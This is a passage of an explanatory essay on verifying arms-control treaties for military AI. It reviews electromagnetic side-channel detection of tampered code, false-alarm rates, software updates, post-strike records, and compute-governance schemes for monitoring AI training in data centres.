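Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019), in *IDEA*, first recorded the signal from a clean device as it ran a trusted program with many inputs. They cut the signal into overlapping snippets, each about five millionths of a second long on their main test board, and merged similar ones to form a dictionary. To monitor another device, their system replaced each snippet of the new signal with the closest dictionary entry. It averaged the squared difference between the real signal and this reconstruction over a short stretch and raised an alarm if the average passed a threshold, so it needed no examples of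 malware.

Khan and colleagues ran their main tests on three small programs on a simple circuit board, with an antenna one to three metres away. Of 2,009 recorded runs, 424 contained an attack. The system detected ransomware and floods of network traffic almost perfectly, but it had more trouble when the attacker had modified the program's own code. To catch every modification, they had to accept false alarms in up to 1% of clean runs for two of the programs and up to 12% for the third. Only 22 of the runs tested this kind of modification, which is the kind a state would make if it secretly gave AI access to a trigger.

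They also attacked a medical syringe pump, a temperature controller for a soldering iron and a robotic arm, each controlled by an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist computer. One attack added only two lines of code. The system caught every attack and raised no false alarms, but they tested it on only 25 attack-free runs of each machine. A system that wrongly flagged 4% of such runs would still have about a 36% chance of raising no false alarms in 25 runs.

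More complicated computers were harder to monitor. On a board running Linux, an intrusion had to last about 800 instructions to be detected reliably, compared with 200 on the simpler board, because the operating system's activity made the signal less regular. Khan and colleagues warn that large programs have too many possible paths to record, since 20 nested yes-or-no choices could produce more than a million. They left processors with several cores to future research. These limits suggest that a sensor would work best on a small weapon-release subsystem with short code and worst on the main computer of a large drone.

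Other experiments support the basic method. *Side-channel based intrusion detection for industrial control systems* (2017) describes a system that could detect even minor malicious changes to a program on a widely used Siemens industrial controller. Help Net Security's *Detect and identify IoT malware by analyzing electromagnetic signals* reports that researchers sorted programs into three types of malware and harmless software with 99.82% accuracy, even though some of the malware was obfuscated. But the researchers trained their models on known malware, and an inspector would have no samples of a state's secret code.

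None of these experiments tested a device whose owner was helping the attacker. Khan and colleagues assume that the monitor has a correct record of the clean program that no one has tampered with. In an arms inspection, the owner supplies the drone and might run forbidden code while the sensor is building its dictionary, so that the sensor would classify that code as normal. The owner could also study the sensor and write code whose emissions resemble those of the approved code.

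### False alarms

When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if sensors detect 99% of violations. Suppose inspectors fit sensors to 1,000 drones and the owner secretly alters five. If the sensors catch 99% of altered drones and wrongly flag 1% of unaltered ones, they will flag about five altered drones and ten unaltered ones on average, so only about a third of the alarms are real. If the sensors catch all five but have a false-alarm rate of 12%, as in the hardest of the malware tests, they raise about 124 alarms, of which only 4% are real.

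Checking each drone once a day at a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about ten false alarms every day. Continuous monitoring would therefore need a much lower rate, and using a stricter alarm threshold to achieve it would mean missing more small changes.

Mittelsteadt replies that "half measures are acceptable" in verification, because inspectors can still use an uncertain alarm to decide where to look. The example partly supports him, since opening 15 drones is far less work than opening 1,000, and the 15 would probably include all five altered ones. His argument fails if false alarms become so common that inspectors stop following them up, or if the owner can blame every real alarm on a faulty sensor.

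Sensors on a weapon can also give wrong results for many reasons. Mittelsteadt notes that a chip's emissions change as it wears out, so even a drone running only permitted code would gradually stop matching its dictionary. Inspectors could record a new one, but they would have to inspect the drone again first, or they might record forbidden code as normal. He also worries about interference from power lines and radar jammers. Khan and colleagues tested the effect of interference by adding artificial noise to their signals. On a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is guesswork, their system scored 99.6% with light noise, 95% with more, and only 67% with strong noise. Filters can remove interference at frequencies away from the processor's clock, and *Detecting Code Injections in Noisy Environments Through EM Signal Analysis* (2022) explores ways to clean up the rest, but a powerful jammer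 near the drone would still be a severe test.

Mittelsteadt also worries that a deep learning model might alter itself in use and so change its emissions. Engineers can prevent this by freezing the model's weights before they install it. A retrained replacement is more worrying because, if it has the same structure as the old model, it performs the same operations in the same order with different weights, and a sensor might not detect the change. A hash would reveal the swap if inspectors had included the weights in it.

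### Updates on the eve of war

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth consider software updates a basic weakness of inspections. They argue that even if governments agree to them, inspections "will remain a weak solution" unless states can confidently deal with changes that spread much faster than new missiles.

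They cite Mittelsteadt's report when discussing possible remedies, and accept that continuous monitoring might help. But it would need better technology and a lasting commitment to intrusive checks, and it could be dangerous in a crisis. For example, if a state improved its drones' software when war seemed imminent, the sensors would raise an alarm and its rivals could assume that it was breaking the treaty.

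Mittelsteadt argues that an alarm need only prompt another inspection. This works much better in peacetime than on the eve of a war, when a government is unlikely to let foreign inspectors open its drones and its rivals may not want to wait for the result. Militaries also have the most reason to update their software then. States could agree to announce updates in advance, but a state preparing to cheat would also announce its update and describe it as harmless. The Nitze standard requires detection early enough to respond. An alarm might arrive in time without anyone being able to tell whether it indicated cheating.

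Scharre and Lamberth suggest building the compliant code into the hardware, which would avoid many of these alarms. A manufacturer can store the code in read-only memory, which the weapon cannot overwrite, or design a chip whose circuits carry out only the approved functions. To change the rules for firing, the owner would then have to replace a part in every drone instead of sending out a file, which would take longer and leave more evidence.

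Fixed code would suit a checkpoint or weapon-release subsystem, whose code should be short and seldom need changes. If inspectors monitored only that part, the owner could update the rest of the drone at any time, even on the eve of war, without setting off an alarm. But the owner could not quickly repair a flaw in the fixed code, so engineers would have to get it right before production, perhaps with mathematical proofs like those that protected DARPA's helicopter. Inspectors would still need to check that each chip held the approved code, that nobody had replaced it since, and that no other circuit could fire the weapon.

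## Reception and later verification proposals

Later researchers have made little use of Mittelsteadt's report. Scharre and Lamberth cited it in 2022 when discussing remedies for the software-update problem. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) cited it alongside two other works on whether AI arms control is feasible and desirable, but did not discuss its mechanisms.

Harack, Trager and colleagues discuss one of Mittelsteadt's proposals in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study from Oxford University's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In a footnote, they cite him for the idea, introduced with the words "very speculatively", that a weapon's Van Eck radiation could identify the software it is running. They are unsure this would work against a state trying to deceive inspectors, and they note that the weapon would have to be switched on. They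 also consider his main idea, showing that AI cannot reach functions such as firing, but they cite a 2019 paper by Ronald Arkin and others for it. That idea apparently existed before Mittelsteadt built his scheme of zones and checkpoints around it.

Three studies that one might expect to cite Mittelsteadt's report do not list it. They are Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of what nuclear verification can teach AI treaties and two surveys of the field, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Some of their proposals resemble his, but hashing and tamper detection are standard tools in computer security, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The most likely reason for the omission is that these studies are about data centres, while Mittelsteadt wrote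 about weapons.

### Checking how a weapon was used

Mittelsteadt wanted to inspect weapons before they are used, whereas Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann had proposed in 2013 to check attacks afterwards. Under their plan, which Altmann restated in 2024, a military keeps secure records showing that a human ordered each attack. It can keep the records secret while committing to their contents with a cryptographic hash. If inspectors later question an attack, the military produces the record and the inspectors check it against the hash.

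Harack and colleagues think this would need no speculative technology, only some changes to how data flows through a weapon. A weapon that operates alone for months may not have room to store a full record. Keeping the records at a military base solves that problem, but inspectors may then doubt that the records came from the weapon. Sending hashes to inspectors could also reveal how many weapons a state is operating. Harack and colleagues suggest combining the hashes from many weapons and delivering them once a day or once a week. This would also avoid a drawback of Mittelsteadt's "hashing device", which was that a drone would broadcast its position during a mission.

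If records of use included the times when a target was proposed and the order was given, they would show how long the operator had to decide, which a design inspection cannot. In the Minab case, a record of what the people in the chain of command saw might have shown that the school was still labelled as a military compound.

However, a matching hash proves only that nobody has altered the record since the military made it. Inspectors still have to read the record and judge whether it was true when it was made. Harack and colleagues warn that human readers would learn about the state's operations, personnel and equipment. They would prefer software to check the records without showing them to anyone, but they expect this to be extremely hard because legal rules on the use of force are difficult to turn into a program. A state could instead open its records only after a war ends, or some years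 later. This might still deter some abuses, although its rivals would trust a late check less.

In 2025 Zachary Kallenborn proposed forensic examination of weapons after use, which depends less on the owner's honesty. Experts studied the Molniya that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia without Russia's help, although they were lucky that its module was not encrypted. Harack and colleagues describe a possible remedy, in which a state loads an approved model onto a weapon in a secure facility and the weapon encrypts it with a key tied to its hardware. Inspectors record a fingerprint of the encrypted model. They can later check the weapon or its wreckage against that fingerprint to confirm, without seeing the model, that nobody has changed it. Nobody is known to have built the necessary hardware, and Harack and colleagues guess that it would take several years.

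Records and forensics both come too late to meet Nitze's standard in the most serious case. If a state secretly gave AI control of its whole drone fleet in peacetime, there would be no suspicious attack to investigate until war began. Design inspections could in principle catch the change earlier, but a state that refuses them might still agree to explain a particular strike, especially one that killed civilians.

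### Shavit's scheme for large training runs

Mittelsteadt complained that AI has no standard ingredients for inspectors to look for, but training the largest models requires hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Researchers in compute governance, the oversight of AI through the chips and data centres it depends on, have built their proposals around this requirement.

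Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb, so inspectors cannot tell which just by seeing them. Likewise, a data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a harmless model or a forbidden one. His scheme therefore gives inspectors evidence of what the chips have done.

One later proposal would record snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, on the chips that train it. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights among many chips. At random moments, each chip's firmware, its built-in software, would briefly pause the chip, copy its share of the weights to storage that the owner controls, and compute a hash of the copy. The chip would keep the hash or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The weights at any moment result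 from all the training so far, so the snapshot identifies the training run that produced it.

The snapshot contains only a fragment of a model, and inspectors cannot tell from it what the developer trained the model on. Developers would therefore keep a transcript of every run, with the training data, the settings and copies of the whole model saved at intervals, and give inspectors hashes of it. Developers would later load the real transcript into a sealed computer cluster that both sides trust and repeat a few short stretches of the training there. Training from one saved copy should produce a model very close to the next saved copy, though probably not identical, because small hardware variations add up. The cluster could then check the transcript against the treaty, for example by adding up the computing power used or testing the finished model, and report only the result.

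Inspectors would also visit a random sample of chips, or have them sent to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Governments would track chips from the factory and keep a directory of owners, so that they know which chips exist. This is feasible because few factories can make advanced chips. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen that could make the kind used for efficient training.

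The number of inspections needed depends on the size of the forbidden run and the number of chips among which it could be hidden. Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, and secretly uses about 3,800 of them for a month, enough for roughly 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips involved will have at least one by the end of the month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and the chance that 62 inspections find nothing is 0.964<sup>62</sup>, or about 10%. Inspecting 62 chips every month comes to 744 inspections a year, close to Shavit's estimate of 771 for a 90% chance of detection.

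He assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of this size. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspections required would rise with the number of chips and fall as runs got larger.

This calculation is more reliable than the same one for a fleet of identical drones, which may all fool an inspector in the same way. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors choose the chips at random, so the owner cannot predict which ones they will check. But a fault in the firmware or the chip's design could still stop every chip from recording accurately. Shavit recommends that manufacturers publish the designs of the security circuits so that rival governments can examine them, though he leaves supply-chain attacks as an unsolved problem.

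Shavit also leaves open how to make a transcript that nobody can convincingly fake. Existing methods were rules of thumb without a proof of security, and his scheme needs something stronger than they were meant to provide. Inspectors also have no simple way to tell when data-centre chips are doing other work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt until they have one. Like Mittelsteadt, he presents his scheme as a list of engineering problems to solve rather than a finished system.

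### What Shavit leaves out

Shavit's scheme would do very little to control the AI in a drone. It excludes small training runs, which people can often do on a few consumer graphics cards, and Shavit gives computer vision for terrorist drones as an example of the harm small models can cause. It also excludes copies of finished models. Once someone has trained a large model, others can copy its weights without detection and run them on consumer hardware, since inference needs much less communication between chips. Policing this through hardware would mean watching what individuals do on their own computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds.

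The AI found in Russian drones falls well outside the limits Shavit proposes. The drones run finished models on a Raspberry Pi or Jetson module, and developers can often train the narrow machine vision they need without a large data centre. Mittelsteadt's inspectors would check the drone itself for inference, while Shavit's would check data centres for large-scale training. A developer could therefore pass Shavit's inspection even if its drone broke a treaty that only Mittelsteadt's inspection covers.

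The two approaches might both apply to a networked weapon. If a computer in a data centre chooses the targets, an inspector who opens the drone will not find the AI, but monitoring the data centre might reveal it. Shavit suggests that chips could also take snapshots during inference. This would help inspectors identify the model, but they would still need to find out whether a person approved its choices.

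### Later designs for data centres

Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The first uses security features built into the chips, as in Shavit's scheme. The second uses network taps, which copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with what the owner has declared. The third uses sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much computing a data centre has done and check that the declared work accounts for it. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

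Baker and colleagues intend each layer, when complete, to verify compliance by itself, so that if one fails, the others can still work. This deals with unreliable tools better than repeating one test does, because a flaw in a chip does not stop an engineer from reporting a secret project. The human layers need the least preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

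*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) concentrates on equipment that could be added to existing data centres. Cankaya works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In his design, network taps record the chips' work and send inspectors signed hashes of it, while the owner keeps the readable data. Inspectors later choose random pieces of the record, which the owner must enter into a sealed facility with no outside connection. Computers there repeat the work to check whether it produces the recorded results, then release an answer in a form both sides agreed in advance.

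No digital part of the system needs the trust of both governments, because each can run the same calculation on its own processors and they can compare the answers. A companion proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), applies this principle to hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The same problem arises in Mittelsteadt's proposal, where inspectors and a drone's owner must both trust the device that reads the drone's memory.

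Several of Mittelsteadt's ideas recur in these designs, with useful changes. He proposed hashing a weapon's code, which causes problems at every legitimate update because the hash changes too. Shavit and Cankaya instead hash a record of the work the chips did, so developers can change their code as often as they like, as long as the record matches their account of that work. Like a verification zone, the sealed facility limits what inspectors see, but it can keep even the code under examination secret from them.

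Like Mittelsteadt, Cankaya also proposes using sensors. Inspectors would monitor data centres for suspicious radio and sound signals, using equipment that can send them nothing except an alarm. Mittelsteadt wanted to use emissions to detect a change in software, whereas Cankaya wants to detect data leaving through a hidden channel. Detecting such a leak is probably easier, because the sensor doesn't have to recognise how a complicated program normally behaves.

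False alarms remain a problem. Cankaya notes that a hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flips one bit. If states can excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, the system deters nobody, but treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. He therefore wants states to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations. Such investigations would be easier in a data centre, where the evidence stays in storage, than on a drone that may have been shot down.

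### How much of this exists

Because customers want protection from hackers, AI chips already commonly have security features that Baker and colleagues would build on. These include secure boot, which makes a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing, which protects data from a machine's operator and other users while the chip is working on it. But Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies they describe "have yet to be built or stress-tested". Suitable network taps and sensors may still need designing, and states would have to build the clusters that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

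Scher and Thiergart, also at MIRI, reached a similar judgement in 2024. Most of the mechanisms they reviewed were immature, and many were only ideas. They estimated that a government that made them a priority could have minimal versions in months and stronger ones in a few years, and that physical inspections of data centres could often take their place until then. Cankaya's system is a working draft, and he asks readers to find its mistakes before anyone tests it in a laboratory. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that a consortium of the US government and industry set up test sites for such hardware and build a fully verifiable data centre.

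The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its Scientific Advisory Board, is more optimistic about simpler measurements. It lists the amount of computing power, its location and its division between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify immediately or soon. Cankaya doubts that such totals are enough. They could reveal a large undeclared project but would provide little evidence of whether a permitted model was doing forbidden work, which is the harder question for any limit on military AI.

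### Why weapons are harder to monitor

Harack and colleagues compared several kinds of AI agreement and estimated how well states could verify each one immediately and after five years of serious effort. They estimated that rules on computing in data centres would go from unverifiable to verifiable in that time, while the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons would improve only from "very limited" to "limited". They thought an emergency programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that broader coverage would take one to three years of intense work.

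Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about weapons mainly for political reasons. They consider it technically possible to show that AI cannot reach a weapon's trigger, or that the weapon's computer is too weak for full autonomy. These ideas resemble Mittelsteadt's zones and his check for AI chips. But nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, and inspectors would have to repeat the demonstration in some way for every weapon of the same type. To limit what inspectors see, Mittelsteadt proposed opening as few subsystems as possible. Harack and colleagues accept that limited inspection might work if someone invents a way to examine a weapon without revealing its design, and point to methods that physicists have proposed for comparing nuclear warheads without disclosing how the warheads work.

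Much of the recent progress in AI verification relies on physical conditions that a weapon lacks, so it does not make Mittelsteadt's original problem much easier. Like weapons, data centres hold military secrets, but they stay in one place. Cankaya's design depends on guards, cameras and regular cabling checks, which nobody could provide for a drone over a battlefield. A data centre's owner can also store years of records and send samples to a sealed facility next door.

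More thorough monitoring is not always more acceptable, even in a data centre. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security publication War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) uses the history of arms control to argue that better monitoring can itself expose secrets. He begins with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy and offered two or three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. The two countries eventually banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from a distance, but not underground tests.

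Ben Harack, the Oxford study's lead author, is more hopeful. In *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace* (2026), he argues that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Cankaya's system is meant to do this by giving inspectors hashes and agreed answers while the data stays in the building. But its taps would have to copy enough information, including business secrets and customers' data, to identify every piece of work the chips do. A government would need great confidence in the equipment before letting a rival help install it.

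The danger is greater with weapons, whose code could show an enemy how to disable them. Shavit notes that the strictest verification measures in past arms control may have made states less likely to comply. Parties to a treaty on military AI may therefore have to accept less evidence than the technology could provide.
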